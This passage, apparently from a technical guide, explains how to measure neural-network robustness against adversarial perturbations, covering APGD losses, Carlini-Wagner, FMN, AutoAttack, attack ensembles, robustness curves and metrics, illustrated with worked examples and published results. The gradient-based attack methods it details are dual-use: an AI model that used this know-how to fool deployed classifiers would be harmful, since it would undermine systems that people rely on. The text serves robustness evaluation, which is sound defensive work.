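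Croce and Hein measured the effect of the loss on 43 networks hardened against L∞ attacks. Average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the difference of logits and 48.5% with the ratio. On individual networks, accuracy under the difference of logits was up to 21 percentage points higher than under the ratio, and at most 5 points lower. For networks hardened against L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference. Cross-entropy sometimes gives the stronger attack. On the hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it left 45.8% accuracy after 20 steps, while the difference of logits left 46.8% after 30. It is therefore safer to run the attack with more than one loss.

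### Targeted and untargeted search

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack pushes the prediction towards one chosen class t, for example by lowering the cross-entropy for t instead of raising it for the true class. The evaluator can run a targeted attack for each of several classes and count any misclassification as a success, even if the predicted class isn't t. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the untargeted search as a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every target in turn.

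Croce and Hein compared untargeted APGD with a targeted version aimed at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 networks (29 of the 30 defended against L∞ attacks and all six defended against L2 attacks).

 

Most of the gains were between one and five points, but one network's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. Part of the advantage may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted attack had five. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

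### Minimum-norm attacks

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which search for a misclassification within a perturbation limit ε that the evaluator sets beforehand. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. It returns one distance per input, so a single run gives the accuracy at every ε.

Carlini and Wagner turned this search into a trade-off between the size of the change and the network's margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. In a general form, their attack minimises

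‖δ‖ + c · max(margin(x + δ), 0)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change in the chosen norm. The second term disappears once the network is wrong, so the attack gains nothing by making the wrong answer more confident.

The constant c sets the weight given to misclassification. For the linear score of 0.9, each unit of L2 change lowers the margin by 2.29. If c is below 1/2.29, or about 0.44, the objective is smallest when the input is unchanged, so the attack finds no adversarial example. Above that value, the minimum is at the exact answer, an L2 change of 0.393. In a deep network the right c differs from image to image, so the attack uses binary search to find it, rerunning the whole optimisation for each value.

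Carlini and Wagner's attack became known for breaking defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which needs no search for c. FMN is a form of PGD that alternates between updating the perturbation and updating ε.

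One update changes ε. Until the attack finds an adversarial example, it sets ε to an estimate of the distance to the boundary, treating the network as linear. It divides the margin by the rate at which the best direction lowers the margin, then adds the result to the size of the current change. For the linear score under L∞, this gives 0.9/3.5 = 0.257 at the first attempt. After a success, the attack shrinks ε by a small fraction to test a smaller change. If the network's answer becomes right again, the attack enlarges ε slightly. With a fraction of 5%, a success at 0.300 leads to a try at 0.285, and if that fails, the next try is at about 0.299. The fraction shrinks over the run, so ε settles near the distance to the boundary.

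The other update moves the image. It takes a gradient step that lowers the margin, projects the change to within the current ε, and clips the pixels to valid values. The attack keeps the smallest successful change found so far. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the settings of this attack, starts with no limit on ε so that the attack can explore freely in its first steps.

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with older attacks on 1,000 test images per dataset, allowing each attack at least 1,000 forward passes per image and choosing the best settings for every image. On the hardened MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the median L2 change was 4.22 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.23 for FMN. An evaluator who used only the Carlini-Wagner attack would have overstated the network's median robustness more than threefold. Under L∞ on the same network, however, an attack that follows the decision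 boundary found a slightly smaller median change than FMN, 0.330 against 0.339.

### AutoAttack

Each of these attacks works well on some networks and badly on others, and each leaves settings to the evaluator. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove both problems. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all four fail:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** makes one untargeted run of 100 iterations.
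- **APGD with the targeted ratio loss** makes 100 iterations for each of nine target classes.
- **FAB**, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, is a minimum-norm attack. It approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and steps towards the nearest point on it, again with 100 iterations for each of nine targets.
- **Square** uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change if the network's output scores move in the right direction, for up to 5,000 tries.

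Square needs only the network's output scores, so it can succeed where the gradients are useless.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks with deterministic outputs. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one network, by more than 10 points on 13 networks and more than 30 on eight. On the remaining network, its result was within 0.03 points of that from a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, which requires far more computation.

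The table shows robust accuracy (%) under each part for four of the networks, labelled by their creators.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.60 |
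| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |

On Xiao's network, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while Square did better than every gradient-based attack. On Pang's network, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at almost 90%, but the targeted ratio loss reduced it to zero. The targeted ratio loss was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some network. Square was the strongest on MNIST, including on the network for which Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that PGD was close to the best gradient-based attack. Their conjecture did not cover gradient-free attacks like Square, but the result shows that testing with only gradient-based attacks can miss adversarial examples.

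Networks with random outputs need a different version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step and left out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can make the network classify them correctly again.

AutoAttack was proposed as a minimum test for new defences and soon became the standard one. By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 defences and listed the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

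In 2026 the leaderboard's ranking still relied on AutoAttack, but Scionis and colleagues showed that newer combinations of minimum-norm attacks can match or beat it. They tested their largest combination on 13 networks that they had not used to choose the combinations. It came at least as close as AutoAttack to the smallest known changes on all 13 networks under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L∞. The L∞ margins were mostly less than a percentage point, on a scale where 100% means matching the smallest known change on every input. The comparison also somewhat favours the new combinations, because they are made up of attacks from the same pool that was used to find the smallest known changes. AutoAttack therefore remains a reasonable choice for a single L∞ limit, but it has no L0 version and has to run again for every ε.

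### Choosing an implementation

Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original researchers' code. They ran them on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, and allowed each attack a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each implementation by how close its changes to the images came to the smallest that any of the attacks had found, with 100% as the best possible score.

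Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored about 26%. The ART version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its allowed passes before it could try smaller perturbations. Without a cap on passes, the extra starts might have helped. This weakness would be easy to overlook because the ART version still fooled the networks on 98.8% of images when the perturbation could be as large as necessary.

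A later implementation of an attack can outperform the original. On ImageNet under L∞, the original APGD code scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib uses the ratio loss by default. The loss may not explain the whole gap, since Croce and Hein found an average difference of only about five points of robust accuracy between the two losses.

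Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors. One library's version of DeepFool, an older minimum-norm attack, stops with an error on certain labels, and the L0 version of FMN in the Foolbox library can crash during projection. The original code of a boundary-following attack crashes if any image in the batch still lacks an adversarial starting point. An evaluator will notice these crashes but may miss an unsuitable default setting, which produces a plausible curve that is too high.

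The best-scoring implementations came mostly from AdvLib, Foolbox and the original researchers, but these results are for the versions available in 2024, and later releases may differ. With any library, the evaluator should set the loss and the number of steps and restarts herself, and make sure that the program returns the best point it found. She can then test the program on a public network with a known result. For example, AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network to 44.04% on the full test set at an L∞ limit of 8/255. If her program leaves the accuracy several points higher, it is missing adversarial examples that other software can find.

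## Building the accuracy curve

A robustness curve combines the results of attacks on individual inputs across a whole test set. To build it, the evaluator can either run a minimum-norm attack once on every input and sort the distances it finds, or run a fixed-budget attack on every input at several values of ε and count how many inputs the model still classifies correctly at each value.

A test set of ten images shows how both work. On these images, minimum-norm attack A finds smallest L∞ changes of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.15. The network misclassifies the first image without any change, so its distance is 0.

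### Sorting the distances from one run

With a minimum-norm attack, the procedure has four steps:

1. Classify the unaltered inputs and record a distance of 0 for each one the network gets wrong.
2. Run the attack once on every other input and record the size of the smallest change that fools the network.
3. Record an infinite distance for any input on which the attack finds nothing.
4. Sort the distances. The accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose distance is larger than ε.

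An input whose distance equals ε counts as an error, because the attacker may make a change of exactly that size. The ten images give this curve:

| ε | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

Accuracy falls by 20 points at 0.02 because two images share that distance. It stays constant between the values in the table. The median distance is 0.04, halfway between the distances of the fifth and sixth images.

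This method takes little compute, as Carlini and colleagues point out, because the evaluator only has to move a threshold along the sorted list. An attack of 1,000 steps needs about 2,000 passes through the network per input, one forward and one backward for each step. After that, the evaluator can read off the accuracy at any ε without running the network again. If the attack fails completely on some inputs, their distances are infinite and the curve stays above zero at every ε.

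### Attacking at every ε

A fixed-budget attack tests only one ε, so the evaluator has to run it again for each point on the curve. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three network designs at ten sizes each. For every network, they computed new adversarial examples at each ε, with PGD and then with AutoAttack. They used only 1,000 test images because the computation required grows with the number of images and the size of the network.

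The evaluator can save some of this work by starting at the smallest ε. If a change of 0.02 makes the network misclassify an image, the same altered image also lies within a limit of 0.05 or 0.10, so she can count that input as an error at every larger ε without attacking it again. Suppose she tests the ten images at ε = 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 with an attack as strong as attack A. She attacks nine images at 0.02, six at 0.05, four at 0.10 and one at 0.15, dropping each image once an attack on it succeeds, for a total of 20 runs instead of 40.

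An adversarial example found at one perturbation limit also counts at every larger limit, but not necessarily at smaller ones. An example found at ε = 0.05 may use the full 0.05, in which case it doesn't show that the model fails at 0.02. The perturbation may also be smaller than the limit, so the evaluator should record its actual size to know which smaller limits the example counts for.

Carrying successes forward also forces the curve to fall or stay level, which can hide a faulty attack. Carlini and colleagues say that if an attack's success rate drops as ε grows, the attack is probably flawed. To keep this check, the evaluator can attack a small sample of inputs at every ε, without dropping any, and plot those results separately.

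### Searching for each input's smallest ε

The evaluator can search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each input, instead of using the same values of ε for every input. Cinà and colleagues used this method to compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm attacks. Under L∞, they start at 1/255, then double ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one value at which the attack fails and another at which it succeeds. A binary search then narrows the gap.

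The smallest change for the seventh image is 0.06, or 15.3/255. The attack fails at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, then succeeds at 16/255. In the binary search that follows, the attack fails at 12/255, 14/255 and 15/255, succeeds at 15.5/255, and fails at 15.25/255. After these ten runs, the evaluator records 15.5/255, or 0.0608, which is within 0.001 of the smallest change.

Cinà and colleagues allowed ten runs and 2,000 passes per image, so each run had about 200 passes, or 100 steps of PGD. A grid of ten values of ε would take up to as many passes, but would show only which two grid values each distance lies between. During a search, however, images in the same batch soon need different values of ε. In 2024, AdvLib was the only one of the six libraries tested that supported this. With the others, the evaluator has to attack images one at a time or group those that share an ε.

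A false failure can also send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose an image's smallest adversarial change is 10/255 and the search has narrowed the range to between 8/255 and 16/255. If the attack wrongly fails at 12/255, the search continues only above that value and overstates the smallest change by at least 20%.

The risk is greater with FGSM. In the earlier one-value example, FGSM succeeds only when ε is between 0.1 and 0.3, so a search that starts at 0.4 would keep doubling ε and never find the smaller values that work. The appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) describes a line search over ε before the binary search for FGSM, which reduces this risk.

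Neither method is better for every norm. The table shows the best average scores Cinà and colleagues measured on five CIFAR-10 networks. The best possible score is 100%.

| Norm | Best minimum-norm attack | Best fixed-budget attack with a search over ε |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 98.4% | 66.7% |
| L1 | 93.2% | 90.9% |
| L2 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| L∞ | 90.8% | 97.6% |

All the attacks had the same limit on passes, so extra computation does not explain the differences. The results also depend on which attacks existed in 2024. Researchers had long concentrated on fixed-budget attacks under L∞, which may explain much of the lead in the last row. The search can also be slow. On ImageNet under L1, APGD with a search scored 98.0% and a minimum-norm attack scored 97.3%, but APGD took about three times as long, partly because of its original code.

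### Changing the attack settings with ε

Attack settings that work at one ε can fail at another. Ten PGD steps of 2/255, starting from the original image, can change a pixel by at most 20/255. This is enough for ε = 8/255 but not for ε = 32/255, so the measured curve is flat beyond ε = 20/255.

An attack limited to changes of 20/255, or about 0.078, could never fool the three of the ten images that need changes of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.15. Accuracy would stay at 30% for every larger ε, and an evaluator could mistake this plateau for real robustness.

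For a fixed number and size of steps, a random start lowers the largest ε at which the attack can reach every allowed perturbation. A pixel may start at one end of its allowed range when the adversarial example lies at the other, up to 2ε away. Ten steps of 2/255 can cover that distance only when ε is 10/255 or less.

A step size of 2/255 is too large when ε is very small. At ε = 1/255, it is as wide as the whole allowed range, so every step takes a pixel to one end of that range. The attack then tests only images in which nearly every pixel has moved by the full 1/255, and it can jump back and forth between two of them.

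One remedy is to make the step size proportional to ε. Dong and colleagues set it to 0.15ε in most of their experiments and took 20 steps, so the steps could cover a total distance of 3ε at any perturbation size. The step was 1.2/255 at ε = 8/255 and 4.8/255 at ε = 32/255. Each point on the curve then takes the same amount of computation, but a large step can jump over a small region of adversarial examples.

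The other remedy is to keep the step size and take more steps. According to Carlini and colleagues, the number of steps an attack needs is generally proportional to ε and inversely proportional to the step size, so an evaluator who uses ten steps at 8/255 would need about 40 at 32/255. Carlini and colleagues also report that attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps of one brightness level, so ten steps are few even at 8/255.

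APGD avoids most of this tuning because it starts with steps of 2ε and shortens them when progress slows. Scionis and colleagues built a minimum-norm version, APGDmin, which changes ε during the run and rescales the step size in proportion. Other minimum-norm attacks also don't need a list of ε values, but they still need enough steps to succeed on the images where the model is hardest to fool. The evaluator should test any attack's settings at both ends of the curve.

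### Keeping the smallest change found by any attack

Different attacks fail on different inputs, so the evaluator can get a lower and more accurate curve by combining several. For each input she keeps the smallest successful change that any attack has found:

d*(x) = the smallest of d₁(x), d₂(x), …, dₙ(x)

Here dᵢ(x) is the distance found by attack i. Scionis and colleagues call the resulting curve the attack frontier. The table adds attack B to the example.

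| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Attack B | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Frontier | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Attack B does worse than attack A on five images, but it reduces the distance for image 8 from 0.08 to 0.04 and for image 10 from 0.15 to 0.07. At ε = 0.07, accuracy is 30% under attack A and 20% under attack B. The frontier gives 10%, because only image 9 is still classified correctly under both attacks. Choosing the stronger attack at each ε would have given 20% here.

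Averaging accuracy over the two attacks would be even worse. It would give 25%, and adding an ineffective third attack would raise the average further, even though the network had not changed. Dong and colleagues repeat this criticism of DeepSec, an earlier testing platform that averaged a defence's results over attacks.

Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst case across attacks for each input, though they note that the strongest single attack often gives almost the same result. Even a small difference is worth including, because each additional misclassified image comes with an adversarial example that the evaluator can check.

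Adding an attack to the pool can lower the frontier but never raise it, and the frontier remains an upper bound on the ideal curve.

### The area under the curve

To summarise a curve in one number, the evaluator can compute the area under it:

A = ∫ R(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε₀

R(ε) is the measured accuracy and ε₀ is the end of the range. If the curve has reached zero by ε₀, the area under the curve equals the average distance, so a smaller area means the attack needed smaller changes on average. For attack A, the ten distances add up to 0.52, so the area is 0.052. The distances on the frontier add up to 0.40, so the area is 0.040.

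An evaluator who has accuracies only at separate values of ε can approximate the area with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) use it in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*:

A ≈ sum of (R(εᵢ) + R(εᵢ₋₁)) / 2 × (εᵢ − εᵢ₋₁)

Under attack A, accuracy is 90%, 40%, 10% and 0% at perturbation sizes of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. With these four points, the trapezoidal rule gives an area of 0.0325 + 0.0125 + 0.0025 = 0.0475, about 9% below the exact value. McCoppin and colleagues advise spacing the points finely enough to produce a smooth curve and separate the networks being compared, though this requires many more attacks.

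The area also depends on what the evaluator plots. Gupta and colleagues plot the error rate instead of accuracy, so a smaller area means a more robust network. Over a range that ends at 0.15, attack A's error curve has an area of 0.15 − 0.052 = 0.098. Extending the range to 0.20 raises that area to 0.148, while the area under the accuracy curve stays at 0.052. The area under an error curve means little unless the range is known.

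### The Attack Optimality Index

The area can also measure how close an attack comes to the frontier. Cinà and colleagues introduced such a measure under the name of optimality, and Scionis and colleagues call it the Attack Optimality Index:

AOI(a) = (R(0) × ε₀ − Aₐ) / (R(0) × ε₀ − A*)

Aₐ is the area under the curve of attack a, A* is the area under the frontier, and R(0) is the clean accuracy. Both areas are measured from 0 to ε₀, where the frontier reaches zero. An attack that caused no new errors would leave an area of R(0) × ε₀. The index is the share of the removable area that the attack removes.

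In the example, the frontier reaches zero at ε₀ = 0.10, and clean accuracy is 0.9, so the product is 0.09. Attack A's area over this range is 0.047. It is smaller than 0.052 because image 10 now contributes 0.10 instead of 0.15. The index is:

(0.09 − 0.047) / (0.09 − 0.040) = 0.043 / 0.050 = 0.86

The same calculation gives attack B an index of 0.84. The two attacks have almost the same index individually, but their combination has an index of 1 because they make up the entire pool.

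An index of 1 means only that no attack in the pool did better. If a third attack halved every distance on the frontier, Attack A's index would fall from 0.86 to 0.48, even though its own results had not changed.

A single resistant image can instead raise the index. If image 9 needed a change of 0.50 under both attacks, ε₀ would rise to 0.50 and attack A's index to 0.97, even though attack A would still be just as far behind on images 8 and 10. This may partly explain why good attacks score so close to 100% on large test sets and why differences of less than a percentage point can matter.

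The index also doesn't distinguish a poor result beyond ε₀ from a complete failure. Attack A would still score 0.86 if it had found no adversarial example for image 10. Cinà and colleagues therefore also report the share of images on which an attack succeeds when ε has no limit. A share below 100% indicates a problem with the attack.

### Attack ensembles with a fixed budget

None of the 102 implementations that Cinà and colleagues tested matched the frontier on every network, which is a reason to combine attacks. But running every attack in full takes a lot of computation. Scionis and colleagues designed ensembles of attacks to come close to the frontier with a fixed number of queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass.

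The researchers began with seven minimum-norm attacks, not all of which support every norm. They ran each attack untargeted, then targeted at the nine most likely wrong classes, with five random restarts where the attack allowed them. Each run had up to 1,000 queries, and they recorded the smallest distance found so far every ten queries to work out later what a shorter run would have found.

A simple algorithm then built the ensembles from the results on 17 networks. It starts with no attacks and, at each step, adds some multiple of 100 queries to one attack, choosing the addition with the largest gain in average index per added query. It stops when it reaches the query limit or when no addition improves the index. The researchers saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the one before, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and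 continue the same run if she needs a tighter estimate.

Under L∞, the smallest ensemble uses 800 queries for FMN and the other 3,200 for APGDmin, run with two losses and several restarts. Under other norms, some attacks receive only 100 or 200 queries because longer runs rarely improved the result.

The table gives the average index of each ensemble and of AutoAttack on the 13 networks kept for testing.

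| | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| 4,000 queries | 97.8% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| 8,000 queries | 98.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 12,000 queries | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Under L0, which AutoAttack does not cover, the largest ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the 13 networks, while the smallest ensemble scored as low as 92.5%.

The ensembles do less well if the comparison uses only the usual ε. The next table shows the number of networks, out of 13, on which each ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

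| Queries | L1, whole curve | L1, usual ε | L2, whole curve | L2, usual ε | L∞, whole curve | L∞, usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| 8,000 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| 12,000 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 5 |

The clearest improvement is under L2, where the largest ensemble lowered accuracy at the usual ε by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet network, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the smallest ensemble and 15.5% under the largest. The average improvement under L1 was 0.6 points.

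Under L∞ at the usual ε, AutoAttack left accuracy slightly lower than the largest ensemble did, by 0.2 points on average and 0.9 points on the network with the biggest gap. AutoAttack's lower figures are the better estimates because it fooled the networks on more images within the same limit. Scionis and colleagues note that the comparison favours AutoAttack, which concentrates on one ε, while they chose their ensembles for performance over the whole curve.

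The whole-curve comparison may favour the ensembles because Scionis and colleagues joined AutoAttack's ten or so measured points with straight lines. Where the true curve falls steeply and then flattens, a straight line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker. The L∞ differences are only a few tenths of a point, so this approximation could account for some of them. It is less likely to explain the L2 results, because the ensembles also did better there at the usual ε, where no approximation was needed.

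The number of queries needed depends on how much of the curve the evaluator wants. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has fooled the network, so it needs more queries on more robust networks. At the usual L∞ limit, its average ranged from 192 to 6,691 queries per image across the 13 networks. The published figures work out to roughly 100 queries per image for each percentage point of accuracy that remains. If accuracy averaged 40% over ten values of ε, a curve would therefore take about 40,000 queries per image, more than three times the query budget of the largest ensemble. For a single ε, AutoAttack often needs fewer queries.

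The ensembles also lack a gradient-free attack like AutoAttack's Square, so Scionis and colleagues warn that they do not faithfully test networks with misleading gradients. An evaluator can run an ensemble for the whole curve and AutoAttack at the usual ε, then keep the smaller of the two perturbations for each image on which AutoAttack fools the network. The combined curve can't be higher than either result alone.

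### What a single number hides

Two very different curves can have the same area. Suppose a second network also misclassifies one of the ten images from the start, but each of the other nine needs a change of 0.058 to be misclassified. Its area is about 0.052, the same as that of the first network under attack A. But at ε = 0.05, the second network is 90% accurate and the first only 40%. At ε = 0.08, the second network's accuracy is zero and the first's is still 20%. Which network is preferable depends on how large a change the attacker can make, so the area alone is not enough to choose between them.

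The median, in turn, gives the perturbation size at which half the inputs have failed, but not how far the attack must go to fool the rest. In the example, adding attack B more than halves the distance for image 10 but lowers the median only from 0.04 to 0.035. This insensitivity is useful when an attack fails completely on a few inputs, since their infinite distances make the average infinite but leave the median unchanged. Cinà and colleagues consider it a weakness when testing attacks, because the median can look normal while an attack is failing at large ε.

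The area under the curve can also include accuracy that is too low to be useful. McCoppin and colleagues give the example of a handwriting reader for sorting post, which might save money only if its error rate is 5% or less. They propose measuring the area only up to the ε at which accuracy falls below a minimum useful level. If that level is 50% in the ten-image example, the measured area stops at ε = 0.05, and the area under attack A's curve falls from 0.052 to 0.033.

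Setting a minimum accuracy can change which training method looks best. McCoppin and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with a minimum of 70%. The network trained against L2 changes of 0.5 scored higher than networks trained against larger changes. Training against larger changes raised accuracy at large ε and lowered it at small ε, but most of the gain was at accuracies below 70%.

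The minimum accuracy depends on the application, so two evaluators could reasonably choose different values and reach different rankings. McCoppin and colleagues suggest defaults based on the number of classes, such as 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for 1,000, but few practical systems would be worth using at such low accuracy.

Without correction, even a useless classifier can have a large area under its accuracy curve. An attacker can't change the output of a classifier that gives every image the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy stays at 10% at every ε, and its area grows as the evaluator extends the range. McCoppin and colleagues describe an earlier measure, ARA, that subtracts the accuracy of guessing before computing the area. This removes the credit for guessing but still counts accuracy just above chance as robustness.

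## Why each network must be attacked afresh

To compare two networks, an evaluator needs a robustness curve for each, made with the same attack procedure. She has to run that procedure separately on each network, so that each is tested on examples computed from its own gradients. Testing both on one shared set of altered images would not compare the networks' own weaknesses.

Two linear classifiers show why each network must be attacked afresh. Classifier A computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, as in the earlier FGSM example, and classifier B computes 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃. Each is correct when its score is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), both scores are 0.9. B's weights have the same absolute values as A's in a different order, so the smallest L∞ change that brings the score to zero is 0.257 for both, which makes them equally robust on this input. But FGSM with ε = 0.3 changes the input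 differently for each classifier.

| Altered input | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| Computed on A: (0.3, 0.8, 0.1) | −0.15 (wrong) | 1.65 (right) |
| Computed on B: (0.3, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.75 (right) | −0.15 (wrong) |

An evaluator who tested both classifiers on the first altered input would conclude that B is robust and A is not. With the second input, she would conclude the opposite. Attacking each classifier afresh shows that neither withstands a change of 0.3.

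Real networks trained for the same task have more in common than A and B, so an adversarial image computed on one often fools another. Accuracy on a shared set of these images therefore depends on how similar the tested network is to the one they were computed on, as well as on how robust it is.

Attacking each network separately matters most when the networks differ only slightly. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with three optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy was 46.7% with Muon, 44.1% with SGD and 42.5% with AdamW. If they had computed the adversarial images on the SGD network and reused them on the other two, the SGD network would have faced a white-box attack and the others only a transfer attack. Muon's 2.6-point lead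 over SGD could then have come from the choice of images.

An attack procedure that is strong against one network may be weak against another. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) used the same loss, ε and number of steps to attack several object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the objects in an image. Some were conventional networks and others were spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. At 8/255, ten steps of PGD removed 99.6% of the detections made by a conventional detector, YOLOv3-tiny, but only 29.0% of those made by a spiking one, EMS-YOLO. Nearly all the detections that survived this attack were wrong anyway. A 100-step APGD attack removed 89.0% of EMS-YOLO's detections, so most of the gap came from stopping the attack early. The evaluator should use the same procedure on every network, with enough steps for it to converge on each.

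### Four combinations of source and target

With a baseline and a hardened network, there are two places to compute the examples and two places to test them.

| Examples computed on | Tested on the baseline | Tested on the hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The baseline's own weaknesses | Whether attacks prepared on the baseline still work after hardening |
| Hardened network | Whether the baseline shares the hardened network's weaknesses | The hardened network's own weaknesses |

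Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to measure all four on MNIST in 2014. They hardened a network by adversarial training, giving ordinary images and FGSM examples equal weight. They reported error rates, so a higher figure means a more successful attack.

| Examples computed on | Error of the baseline | Error of the hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Hardened network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

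When each network was tested on adversarial examples made against it, hardening lowered the error rate by 71.5 percentage points, from 89.4% to 17.9%. Testing both networks on the baseline's examples would have shown a similar fall of 69.8 points. Using only the hardened network's examples would have shown a fall of just 23 points, about a third of the improvement.

The improvement may not be due to adversarial training alone. Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer during the same experiments, so the two networks may differ in size. They state ε = 0.25 only for the training and for the baseline's error on its own examples, although they presumably used it for all four figures. In a control experiment, networks trained on images with random noise still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the type of noise, so training on any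 noisy images would not have helped as much.

The hardened network did slightly worse on adversarial examples computed on the baseline than on those computed on itself. This could not happen with a perfect white-box attack, because an attacker with full access to the hardened network can also try images computed on the baseline. FGSM must have missed some of the hardened network's adversarial examples. If ε was the same for both sets, the network's true error rate under attack was at least 19.6%.

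### A defence that removed only the old noise

Reusing the baseline's images happened to give nearly the right answer in the Goodfellow experiment, but it gave the wrong one for a defence described in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014). Gu and Rigazio placed an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, in front of an MNIST classifier. They trained the autoencoder to turn adversarial images back into the originals, then tested it on adversarial images that they had kept out of training.

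The defence worked very well on these images. But the autoencoder and the classifier together form one larger network, so an attacker can compute gradients through both. Gu and Rigazio attacked this combined network afresh and measured the average distortion their attack needed. The table gives results for four classifiers.

| Classifier | Error on old examples, without autoencoder | Error on old examples, with autoencoder | Distortion needed for classifier alone | Distortion needed for combined network |
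|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 99.9% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 99.9% | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400 units | 99.6% | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 100% | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The fresh examples show that the defence made every classifier easier to fool, although the old ones suggest that it had almost solved the problem. Fooling the combined networks took only 40% to 59% of the original distortion. Gu and Rigazio define distortion as the mean squared change per pixel, so the new changes were 63% to 77% as large as the old ones in L2 length.

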